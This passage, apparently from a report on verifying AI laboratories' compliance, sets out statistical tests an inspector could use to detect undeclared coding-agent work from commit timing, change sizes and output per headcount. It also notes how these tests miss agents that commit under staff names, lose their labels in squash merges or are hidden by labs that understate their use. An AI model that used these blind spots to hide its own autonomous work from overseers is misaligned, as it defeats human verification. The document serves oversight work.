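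To test for bursts, the inspector takes the intervals between an identity's commits in the baseline year and finds the length that only 1 per cent of them fall below. She then calculates what percentage of the new intervals are shorter than that. If 1 per cent of the identity's intervals used to be under 40 seconds and 15 per cent are now, its way of working has changed. She can also look for runs of short intervals, such as five in a row, which one accidental double commit wouldn't produce.

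People can produce such runs without typing quickly. A programmer may edit for three hours, then divide the result into ten commits and save them all within two minutes, so that Git gives them author dates seconds apart. Programmers who learn to divide their changes in this way, or move to a team that requires it, will fail the test. The test also can't detect bursts that a squash merge has combined into one commit.

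Agents can raise or lower the burstiness measures. One agent that responds to occasional instructions may make twenty commits in a few minutes and then none for hours, which raises burstiness. Several agents working independently can lower it, even if each commits in bursts, because one agent's bursts fill another's pauses. The combined intervals look increasingly random as the number of agents grows. The inspector should therefore treat a large change in either direction as unusual.

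Parallel work is common among agents in public projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories and found that 79 per cent were open at the same time as another agent's. The figure rose to 93 per cent when the study counted pull requests open within a day of each other. This overlap is a reason not to treat agents' commits as independent, but it doesn't identify an agent by itself, because people also leave several pull requests open while they wait for reviews. Simultaneous editing would be better evidence. If one identity alternates between four branches every minute for an hour, with new work on each, the work is unlikely to come from a single person at a keyboard.

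### What older bots show

Some bots have been committing code for years, so researchers can check these tests on known automation. Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, searched a collection of about 1.7 billion commits for authors with "bot" in their name or email address. After removing ambiguous cases by hand, they had 13,150 bots. For the 454 bots with more than 1,000 commits, they plotted activity by hour of the day. Three researchers sorted the plots independently, and a fourth settled disagreements.

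| Daily pattern | Bots | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, nearly even activity | 100 | 22% | Collects exchange rates every hour |
| Similar to human working hours | 162 | 36% | Responds to pull requests |
| Spikes at a few specific hours | 128 | 28% | Rebuilds a website once a day |
| None of these | 64 | 14% | Updates a software catalogue from two sources |

A test for round-the-clock work would reliably catch only the continuous bots, which make up fewer than a quarter of the total. A bot that rebuilds a website at the same hour every working day has a working-hours share of 100 per cent and an R close to 1, so it looks like an employee with exceptionally regular hours. To catch it, an inspector would also need to look for commits that are too regular in their timing, not just commits spread too evenly across the day.

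Dey and colleagues also built a detector, starting with 20 measures of an author's files, projects and commit times and removing those that contributed little. The best version used six, all concerning files and projects. Measures of commit timing, including the hours when an author was active and how long the author had been active, were not important predictors.

One likely reason is that most bots made too few commits to reveal a daily routine. The median bot had made 2 and the median human 4. Dey and colleagues suggest that some bots were abandoned experiments and that others appeared under several spellings of one name, which divided their commits. They also warn that developers run scripts under their own credentials, which mixes automated and human commits under one identity. An inspector would have the same difficulty at a laboratory that lets agents use staff accounts.

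*BotHawk* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in 19,779 GitHub accounts. Its detector used 17 measures, including how regularly an account's activity repeated and how quickly the account responded to events. Both had zero importance in the finished model, although a separate statistical test suggested a link between regular activity and the type of account. But the detector could also use GitHub's official bot label, and timing measures that add nothing to that label could still be informative without it. The two studies therefore show that a detector can do without timing when it has better information. An inspector has less of that information when agents carry no label and use employees' names, so timing might be more useful to her.

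### Why some automation keeps human hours

Some of the bots kept the same hours as people because people's actions triggered them. When a programmer opens a pull request at 11:00, a bot that checks pull requests responds seconds later. It is idle at four in the morning because nobody is opening pull requests then.

A coding agent that waits for instructions works in much the same way, except that its tasks can take longer. If the delay between instruction and commit doesn't depend on the time of day, the agent's R is the R of the instructions multiplied by the R of the delays. Suppose the instructions follow the earlier human pattern, with an R of 0.33. If each commit is equally likely to arrive at any time up to one hour after its instruction, R stays at 0.33. Delays of up to eight hours reduce it to 0.27, and delays of up to sixteen hours reduce it to 0.14.

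Agents that finish quickly will therefore commit at similar hours to the people who use them, unless they have a queue of overnight work. The comparison with older bots does not hold for an agent that chooses its own next task or receives tasks from other agents, because no human instruction sets its hours. Tests for round-the-clock work are most likely to find this kind of agent, which is also the kind most relevant to a restriction on autonomous research. But commits spread evenly over 24 hours can also come from tasks that a person queued before going home.

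### Measurements of coding agents by hour and weekday

Direct measurements of the hours agents work are scarce. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* reports that 37 per cent of commits containing AI-generated code were made off-hours, compared with 36 per cent of other commits. Data on days of the week are easier to find. The research site Amplifying counts public GitHub pull requests that carry a sign of agent work and compares the average weekday with the average weekend day. The table combines Amplifying's June snapshot, *Coding Agents* (2026), with the August and October editions of its *Agent Trends* (2026).

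| Agent | Type of count | June snapshot | 11 May to 26 August | 11 May to 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Estimate | −14.4% | −10.5% | +0.9% |
| Codex | Estimate | −11.5% | −10.7% | −7.3% |
| Cursor agents | Estimate | −24.1% | −14.9% | −10.6% |
| Copilot agent | Exact | −23.4% | −22.7% | −22.0% |
| Devin | Exact | −27.9% | −17.1% | −12.3% |
| Jules | Exact | +0.2% | −1.3% | −2.1% |
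| All six | Mixed | −13.5% | −10.7% | −2.3% |

The 2.3 per cent weekend dip in the October figures hardly supports Amplifying's conclusion that coding agents are "mostly a workday tool". With that dip, weekends account for 28 per cent of activity, close to the 29 per cent expected if activity were spread evenly across the week. The Copilot agent's dip is much larger, but its weekend share is still 24 per cent.

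The table can't show how much of this comes from agents working unattended. Public GitHub has many hobbyists and students, who may do much of their programming at weekends. Amplifying doesn't publish the same comparison for pull requests without an agent's mark. It interprets the size of the weekend dip as a sign of whether an agent's users are businesses or consumers. If so, the weekend figures measure when people give instructions, and a laboratory's agents might follow its office week more closely than agents on public GitHub do.

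The apparent disappearance of the dip is also doubtful. Claude Code accounts for about two thirds of the pull requests in the October figures, so its change from −10.5 to +0.9 per cent largely determines the total. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that estimates based on agents' declared authorship, which include Claude Code's, can swing by 30 to 40 per cent between measurement runs when the counts are in the millions. Growth also raises the weekend average, because in a period of full weeks starting on a Monday, each weekend comes after that week's weekdays. Amplifying's August edition gives Claude Code 514,000 pull requests in its latest week, and the October edition gives it 1.6 million. Growth at that pace would make the weekend average about 6 per cent higher than the weekday average even if the day of the week had no effect on how much people used the agent.

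The exact counts are a better guide, though the results differ by agent. The Copilot agent's dip barely changed, Devin's shrank by more than half, and Jules never had much of one. Even exact counts depend on agents continuing to identify themselves in the same way. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), published in December, the Copilot agent fell by 99 per cent in four weeks to 170 pull requests a week, and Jules fell to 9. Two such collapses at once look more like a change in the agents' labels or in the tracker than a real decline, although Amplifying treats Copilot's as real.

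Amplifying keeps its exact search queries private, so outsiders can't rerun them. It covers only public repositories, and it misses agents that work under a developer's own name. An inspector would most need to recognise these unmarked agents, and their working hours could differ from those of agents that sign their work.

No known study tests timing alone as a detector of coding agents. Horikawa and colleagues had the data to do so, having summarised the hour and weekday of agent and human commits from 1,226 repositories, but they deliberately left dates and times out of their detector. An inspector who relied on the timing tests would therefore have no published error rate to cite, and would have to measure one on repositories where she already knew which commits agents had made.

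## Comparing the size of changes

Agents may also differ from people in how much code they change at once. An inspector can measure this by counting the lines or files that a commit or pull request alters. As with timing, she needs to know what is normal for people before she can call a change unusually large.

### Sizes of human commits

*The Commit Size Distribution of Open Source Software* (Arafat and Riehle, 2009) measured 8.3 million commits made to 9,363 open-source projects between 1990 and early 2008, long before coding agents existed. It counted lines of program code, excluding comments and blank lines. Of these commits, 12 per cent changed a single line, 47 per cent changed one to ten lines, and 84 per cent changed no more than 100. The median was therefore just over ten lines, and the largest commit changed nearly 7.9 million.

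Commit sizes roughly follow a power law, so the number of commits of size x is proportional to 1/x<sup>a</sup>. Arafat and Riehle estimated that a is 1.86 for the whole distribution. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite mean, so the sample average tends to keep rising as the sample grows and includes ever larger commits. For commits of more than 10,000 lines, they estimated a steeper exponent of 2.37, although it fitted the data less well. With that exponent, the average would settle, but very slowly.

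A single very large commit can raise the average far above the size of a typical commit. If a researcher makes 99 commits of 20 lines each and one that imports a library of 100,000 lines, her average commit is about 1,020 lines and her median is 20. Real data are also skewed. *Developer Belief vs. Reality* (Riehle, Kolassa and Salim, 2014) found that the average open-source commit had 466 lines, while nine in ten commits had no more than 261.

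They also measured private code at the software company SAP, in a mature core system and in 122 research projects during their first three years. The average commit there was 942 lines and the 90th percentile was 462, but commits of one to three lines were again the most common. SAP's research projects probably resemble a laboratory's code more than most open-source projects do. But their developers used an older version-control system that sends each commit straight to a shared server, so the figures are a poor guide to what is normal in Git.

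An inspector should compare the median, 75th percentile and 90th percentile of change size, because a single enormous commit hardly affects them. The median describes a typical change, and the upper percentiles describe large ones.

### What inflates a change

Percentiles don't help when an ordinary practice inflates many commits at once. Generated files often cause this. A researcher who updates one software package may edit a single line, and a tool then rewrites thousands of lines in a file that lists the exact version of every dependency. Programs that save experiment results in the repository also inflate commits. Arafat and Riehle suggest that the very largest commits come from imported libraries, copies of whole projects and mergers of separate repositories.

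Mass renaming also produces large changes with little work. If a function's name appears once in each of 300 files, one command can change it everywhere. Git counts an edited line as one line deleted and one added, so the commit shows 600 changed lines. Moving files can produce an even larger count in a tool that doesn't detect moves. Arafat and Riehle left out 22,429 commits that only moved files.

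Squash merging combines several commits into one, which changes what a commit measures. If a researcher adds 30 new lines in each of ten commits, squashing them produces one commit of 300 lines. A laboratory that adopted squash merging in January 2026 could therefore have a tenfold rise in median commit size on its main branch while everyone worked as before. Squashing can also hide work, because lines that someone wrote in one commit and replaced in the next disappear from the total.

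Squash merges cause a further problem for studies that identify agents by marks in the commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found only 843 commits with a sign of Codex, although another dataset lists 814,522 Codex pull requests. The census attributes the gap to squash merges that erase the agent's name. A study that treats unmarked commits as human would put these large combined commits in the human group.

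### Conflicting measurements of AI commits

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of commit sizes. It covers 128,018 GitHub projects from January 2025 to February 2026, each with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The study identified agent-assisted commits by traces of agents, such as a co-author line, an agent's account name, or a branch name or label on the pull request. In a manual check of about 400 such commits, 2 per cent were clearly misidentified and another 5 per cent were borderline. Commits without a trace counted as human unless they came from a known bot, so the human group includes any agent work that left no trace.

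To limit this problem, Robbes and colleagues compared sizes only in projects that had both agent configuration files and identified agent commits. The median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines (439,439 commits), and the median human commit added 11 (8,968,071 commits). A quarter of agent-assisted commits added more than 114 lines, compared with 41 for human ones. Deletions differed less, with medians of 7 and 5 lines, and the median commit in both groups changed two files. The median commit by older bots added only 4 lines, so large commits are not a general sign of automation.

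*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also found that agent commits were larger, but it compared only 41 commits by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median agent commit added 52 lines, and the median human commit added 28. The average agent commit was 8.1 times as large as the average human one, mainly because of outliers such as an agent commit that added 143,802 lines.

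Even the medians are uncertain with so few commits. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the median of 41 values runs roughly from the 14th smallest to the 14th largest. About 14 of the OpenHands commits (34 per cent) added more than 100 lines, so the interval for the agent's median extends to about 100 lines, roughly twice the reported 52. Among the human commits, 24 per cent added more than 100 lines, and the difference of 10 percentage points is only about one standard error.

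*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found the opposite. It searched GitHub for code comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified 12,749 commits. It compared them with commits made in the same repositories before AI first appeared there. The commits with AI code touched fewer files and changed significantly fewer lines.

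The AI commits in this study were only slightly more likely to fall outside working hours and showed no consistent difference at weekends. But 62 per cent of them fell within the 30 days before a release, compared with 69 per cent of the earlier human commits. The study concludes that developers avoid AI when stability matters most.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict probably comes from the labels, because code comments and co-author lines tend to identify different kinds of work. A comment that credits ChatGPT usually means that a person asked a chatbot for a function, pasted it into a file, and then decided what else to include in the commit and when to make it. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT account for most of the commits found through comments. A co-author line from an agent is more likely to mean that the agent edited the files itself. The small commits and nearly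 normal hours are therefore better evidence about people who use chatbots than about coding agents.

None of these studies applied both labels to the same commits, so they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the tool. The tool certainly matters, since Horikawa and colleagues found medians of 60 changed lines for Claude Code, 26 for the Copilot agent and 21 for people in the same period. An inspector who used a size threshold suited to Claude Code would miss most of Copilot's work.

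The choice of older human commits as controls is a less likely explanation. Horikawa and colleagues' human median was 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, before it rose to 21, so more recent controls would probably have made the AI commits look even smaller. The matching method might have had some effect, though. Matching on similar files and functions in each repository's earlier history could favour human commits that touched many files, since each file offers another chance of a match.

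The kind of task also affects size, and the mix of tasks in a study depends on how the study finds its commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* classified Devin's pull requests and commits separately. Among pull requests with a recognisable type, 45 per cent added features and 27 per cent fixed bugs. Among commits, 21 per cent added features and 46 per cent fixed bugs. A study of Devin's pull requests would therefore contain about twice the proportion of feature work as a study of its commits.

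Robbes and colleagues classified 790 Claude Code commits by kind of task and compared the shares with an earlier study's figures for human commits. The table combines those shares with invented commit sizes, which are the same for people and agents within each kind of task. "Chores" are routine maintenance, such as updating build scripts.

| Kind of change | Invented size | Share of human commits | Share of Claude Code commits |
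|---|---|---|---|
| Chore | 5 lines | 31% | 7% |
| Bug fix | 20 lines | 27% | 30% |
| Other | 30 lines | 25% | 27% |
| New feature | 100 lines | 17% | 36% |

In this illustration, the median commit has 20 lines for humans and 30 for Claude Code. At the 75th percentile, human commits have 30 lines and Claude Code commits have 100. The whole difference comes from the tasks, so an inspector who ignored the tasks would wrongly conclude that agents write more code for the same job.

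### Commits and pull requests give different answers

Studies of pull requests find little sign that agents make larger changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 with 6,135 human ones from January to June 2025. The median number of changed lines was 90 for agents and 88 for humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agent pull requests touched slightly fewer files (3 against 4) and contained fewer commits (1 against 2).

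*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found only negligible differences between agent and human pull requests, with agents changing slightly fewer files on average in every quarter. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that human pull requests were larger in lines and files, but that agents varied considerably. About two thirds of the agent pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's dataset came from Codex, so results for "agents" may largely describe one product. Pham and Ghaleb note that an earlier study of Claude Code alone found more added code.

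The number of commits per pull request could explain how both sets of results are right. Suppose an agent and a person each change about 90 lines, the agent in one commit and the person in two commits of 45 lines. The agent's commit is twice as large, even though both wrote the same amount of code. This twofold difference is close to the ratio in the OpenHands sample but smaller than the nearly threefold difference in *Agentic Much?*.

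Agents that leave traces probably make larger commits than people, but part of the difference comes from the tasks they receive and how they divide their work. A laboratory can change both without using agents, so an inspector has to rule out these factors as explanations for large commits.

### A like-for-like comparison

She should begin with merged pull requests from one repository, because their size doesn't depend on how the author divided the work into commits. For each, she counts the lines that differ between the code before and after the merge. She then removes generated files, imported libraries, simple moves and automatic reformatting, using the same rules for every year and author. She should keep a list of what she removed, since an agent may have written some of it.

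Next she sorts the pull requests by kind, such as features, bug fixes, tests, documentation and maintenance. Whoever sorts them should not see the author or the date. Standard prefixes in commit messages can speed this up. In Robbes and colleagues' sample, 65 per cent of Claude Code's commits had such a prefix. But the agent may have chosen the prefixes itself, so she should check some against the code.

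Choosing a comparison group is harder. Human changes of the same kind, from the same repository and period, would be ideal because they would share the project's needs and rules. But if everyone at the laboratory used agents in 2026, comparing one researcher with her colleagues would not show whether she used them. The inspector could ask staff to complete a few ordinary tasks without agents on monitored computers, but people may not work normally when they know an inspector is watching.

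Otherwise she can use the same repository's pull requests from 2024, if its merge and review rules haven't changed. This is weaker evidence, because human changes may have grown larger since then. The rise in Horikawa and colleagues' human median could reflect that growth or unsigned agent commits counted as human.

For each kind of change, the inspector compares the median and upper percentiles of the two groups. If she wants a single figure, she can average the differences, weighted by the 2024 mix of tasks, so that a shift towards feature work can't produce a difference on its own. The upper percentiles need plenty of data, because only three of 30 pull requests lie above the 90th percentile. As with the timing tests, resampling whole weeks gives a standard error that accounts for busy periods.

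Suppose a laboratory merged 200 feature pull requests in each year. Their median size stayed at 120 lines, but the 90th percentile rose from 600 lines to 4,000. Only about 20 of the pull requests from 2026 were longer than 4,000 lines, so the inspector can read them, ask their authors to explain them, and look for the notes, drafts and earlier versions that people usually leave when they write that much code.

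### What an unusual size can support

A single large commit is weak evidence of agent work. *Agentic Much?* compared the sizes of human and agent-assisted commits, of which 4.7 per cent were agent-assisted. Commits that added more than 1,000 lines were 1.9 times as common among agent-assisted commits as among human ones. Together, these figures imply that agents assisted only about 8.5 per cent of these large commits. The true share is probably higher, since the human group includes some unmarked agent work, but an inspector who assumed that every large commit came from an agent would usually be wrong.

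A lasting increase within several kinds of change is more informative, especially if the merge rules and staff have stayed the same. It shows that the laboratory's way of working has changed, possibly because of agents. Size is also more informative when combined with timing. If an identity commits 2,000 lines of new code ten minutes after its previous commit, and the code is neither generated nor imported, nobody typed it in those ten minutes. The author might have written it over several weeks and committed it all at once, so the inspector should ask for earlier copies.

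Commit size could support a claim that someone used an agent, but not that the agent acted autonomously, since size doesn't show whose idea the change was. An ordinary size doesn't rule out agent use. Half of the agent-assisted commits in *Agentic Much?* added no more than 31 lines, and more than a quarter of the human commits added more than that.

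## Comparing total output with the number of staff

The timing and size tests apply to particular identities or changes. An inspector can also add up all the changes in a repository and ask whether the laboratory's staff could have made them. This works even if agents commit under employees' names, because the total doesn't depend on whose name is on each change.

Suppose H people can each produce at most r changes a month, and the repository gains V changes in that month. People can account for at most Hr of them, so at least

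V − Hr

changes need another explanation. If ten researchers can each complete 20 pull requests a month and the repository gains 260, then at least 60 came from somewhere else. The true number could be much higher, since the researchers may have completed far fewer than 20 each. A result of zero or less doesn't rule out agents either, because a laboratory could keep their output below the limit.

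### Counting staff and removing bots

The headcount H should include everyone who could have contributed code, such as contractors, interns and managers, with part-time staff counted as fractions. A laboratory that wants to hide agent work has a reason to exaggerate H, so the inspector should compare its staff list with payroll or door records. She can't rely on the number of names in the repository, because one person may commit under several identities and an agent may have its own.

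H and r must also refer to the same people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the average developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025, counting only developers who opened at least one that month. When the study included inactive months, they made up 11.8 per cent of the total. If a laboratory lists 500 developers but only 440 were active, a rate of 21 gives 9,240 human pull requests a month, while applying it to the whole list would give 10,500.

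V should exclude conventional bots, or the inspector will mistake routine package updates for evidence of missing staff. The same study identified bots by their account names and email addresses, by branch names that followed a template, and by activity confined to one repository. The researchers settled doubtful cases by hand. Their list of well-known bots includes "copilot", which is reasonable in a study of developers' output, but an inspector who copied the list could delete some of the agent work she is looking for. Before removing an automated account, she should read a sample of its changes for work that doesn't fit its supposed purpose, such as a package updater rewriting a training program.

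### Choosing a rate

The hardest quantity to choose is r. The highest monthly average for the whole staff before agents arrived is a better choice than the record of the laboratory's most productive engineer, which would be far too high because 500 people never all have their best month at once. The best source for this average is the laboratory's own history, since organisations differ in how they divide work into pull requests.

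Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. This is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that the 2024 rate would have been a reasonable guide to what the company's engineers could do without agents.

A laboratory founded in 2025 has no such history, so the inspector would have to borrow a rate from elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has the most useful figures because it followed one company's developers from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code. The company sells business software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company placed no limit on staff use of the tools.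 The paper's dataset contains 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The averages below cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

| Average per developer | January to April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21.2 | 43.4 |
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Share of activity off-hours | 7% | 11% |
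| Hours from first to last event of the day | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The study's main text gives a slightly higher figure of 44.3 pull requests for April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Hiring doesn't explain the rise, because the 246 developers active throughout the study increased their output by even more.

Extra working days explain only a small part of the increase in output. In the study's model, AI use at April 2026 levels raises the number of active days by 13 per cent and pull requests per active day by 59 per cent. Together these increase total pull requests by about 80 per cent, and the extra days account for roughly a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

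Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall. This is good evidence that developers produced more code, though the researchers could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

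It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused. The study compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Adoption raised output by about 12 per cent at first, and the gain grew with use to about 46 per cent by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimated average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. Those methods treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI, so they may understate an effect that grows over time.

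The choice of r depends on what the laboratory has declared about its use of AI, and the cause doesn't matter much. A developer at this company opened about 43 pull requests a month in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, so 43 is a rate for people who direct AI tools. The inspector should use an AI-assisted rate if the laboratory says that its staff direct agents, and a rate from before agents, such as 21, if it says that they write code without AI.

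Even the figure of 21 includes some help from AI, because some developers already used the coding tool Cursor in early 2025. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI. But output was still rising with use when the study ended, so 43 may be too low for a laboratory with newer models and more experienced users.

### Why different units give different answers

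The inspector must also decide what counts as a change. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) shows how much this matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared what the two did next.

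Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140 per cent, and agents that complete tasks on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and issued only 30 per cent more releases (versions packaged for users).

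The next table compares these results with the company's figures. If headcount is steady, the excess as a share of all changes is 1 − Hr/V. When output per person has grown by a factor of k, this share equals 1 − 1/k.

| Unit | Growth at the company | Excess share | Growth on public GitHub | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2.4 times | 58% | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Files | 2.0 times | 51% | 3.9 times | 74% |
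| Commits | 1.9 times | 47% | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.0 times | 51% | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects | – | – | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | – | – | 1.3 times | 23% |

On public GitHub, the inspector would estimate that the same developers produced 94 per cent of their output with AI if she counted lines, but 23 per cent if she counted releases. The company's figures vary much less, partly because the researchers limited the influence of huge pull requests full of generated or imported files, and perhaps because the company's baseline already included some AI use.

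Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in projects and releases to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort.

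A simple version shows the consequences. Let x be the amount of code that reaches a stage, h the human effort at that stage, and Y the stage's output. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made for this illustration, then

Y = (½x<sup>−3</sup> + ½h<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. When x and h are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. After the first doubling, more code adds little to Y unless people can handle more of it.

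A large excess of lines is poor evidence that a laboratory's research has sped up by the same amount. Pull requests are probably the best unit for the headcount calculation, because they lie between the raw volume of code and finished work, and most organisations review them individually. The inspector should still repeat the calculation with commits and lines. If pull requests have doubled and total lines haven't changed, the staff may just be dividing their work more finely.

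The public figures leave out internal company software, which is what an inspector of a laboratory would examine. The matched developers also come from a year earlier, so the estimates could include other changes between the two years, although tests of tools without AI gave Demirer and colleagues some reassurance about the method.

### An illustration with 500 developers

Suppose a laboratory has 500 active developers. After removing bots, the inspector counts 30,000 new pull requests in its repositories in a month, or 60 per developer. She calculates the excess at both of the company's rates, rounded to whole numbers.

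| Rate per developer | Most the staff would produce | Excess | Extra developers who could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, before most AI use | 10,500 | 19,500 | 929 |
| 43, with AI assistance | 21,500 | 8,500 | 198 |

If the laboratory has declared that its staff work without AI, the first row is strong evidence against that claim, because the staff would need to be nearly three times as productive as the company's developers were in early 2025. That ratio is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if r were off by a fair amount.

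The inspector should still consider other explanations before she accuses anyone. The laboratory may have bought another company and imported its history, which can add thousands of old pull requests in a day. It may have employed an outside contractor whose staff are missing from the list, though there would be plenty of evidence of 929 missing people on the payroll. A new rule may require smaller pull requests, or the filter may have missed an unusual bot. She can check most of these explanations in a few days with dates, contracts and a sample of the changes.

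Overwork is also possible. If all 500 developers were active on all 22 weekdays and opened 2.5 pull requests a day, as the company's AI-assisted developers did, they would open 27,500, leaving an excess of only 2,500. Without AI, at 1.4 a day, they would open 15,400, about half of what the repository gained. Working every weekday could therefore explain most of the second row's excess but only about a quarter of the first row's.

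The second row is much weaker evidence because 43 was one company's average in one month, and nobody has shown it to be a limit on what people can do with AI. An average of 60 pull requests a month is fewer than three per weekday. A developer could plausibly give an agent three sets of instructions a day and read the results.

Some people have supervised far more. Anthropic describes a project in April 2026 in which Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, overseen by one engineer who thought the work would have taken a human four years. If each fix was a separate pull request, eleven such engineers could produce the excess of 8,500 in a month. The excess would then be real, but the work would not be autonomous, because a human chose and oversaw each project.

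The same calculation for reviewers is more relevant to autonomy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped largely by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

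At those later rates, 9,600 of the illustrative laboratory's 30,000 pull requests would have no human review, and only 6,300 would have a human reviewer's comment. An inspector can get the real numbers from the server's pull request records. Changes that no human reviewed aren't necessarily autonomous, since a person may have requested them and read the code before opening the pull request. But if nobody can show who requested them either, she has much more reason to suspect autonomous work than from the excess alone.

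### What laboratories report about themselves

Some AI companies already publish figures that an inspector could compare with her own. All of the figures in this subsection come originally from the companies. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

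The headcount calculation gives a similar answer. If each engineer had still written as much code personally as in 2024, people would account for one eighth of the new total, and the other 87.5 per cent would have come from another source. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times what each engineer produced in 2024. People are unlikely to have written more by hand while also directing Claude. Anthropic gives a better explanation in a footnote, where it says that its method misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes automatically generated code.

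Anthropic also warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. These three figures measure different things in different months, but they resemble the pattern on public GitHub, where lines of code increased the most and finished products the least.

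*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50 per cent of Google's new code. A higher percentage at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is more automated than Google, because companies may define new code and AI authorship differently. Anthropic's own figures vary with the definition, and its leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

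In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure that tracks autonomy more closely. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at AL4, where a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

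By Anthropic's measures, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code in May but led about a quarter of the research and development three months later. An inspector who used the code figure to estimate how much research AI led would have overestimated it by a factor of three or more. Anthropic produced the lower figure by examining Slack messages and other internal documents, which an inspector with only the code repository wouldn't have.

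Anthropic acknowledges problems with the new measure, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders also have few ways to check these numbers. Evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET.

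A company that sells coding agents has a commercial reason to report that its own agents write most of its code. If an agreement restricted automated research and the same figure could reveal a violation, the company would have a reason to report a lower one. The figures published in 2026 may therefore be most useful as a record of what each laboratory said before it had a reason to understate its use of agents.

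### Testing output before and after agents are withdrawn

If a laboratory says it stopped using agents on a known date, such as the day an agreement took effect, an inspector can compare its output before and after that date instead of relying on another company's output per person. If agents had been doing a large part of the work and headcount is steady, output should fall. If it doesn't, the laboratory should explain why.

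No known study has measured what happens to output when a company withdraws its agents, so how far it should fall is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which found that developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI and rose afterwards. If the 46 per cent gain reversed completely, output would fall by 1 − 1/1.46, or about 32 per cent. Reversing the entire rise from 21 to 43 pull requests would mean a fall of 51 per cent, and reversing the lower of the two stricter estimates would mean a fall of 12 per cent.

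The drop could also be larger than the original gain. One Anthropic employee said in *When AI builds itself* that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. A team of such people may need time to regain its old speed, and may have to work in code that nobody on the team wrote. But tests and tools that agents built before March would still save time after the agents had gone.

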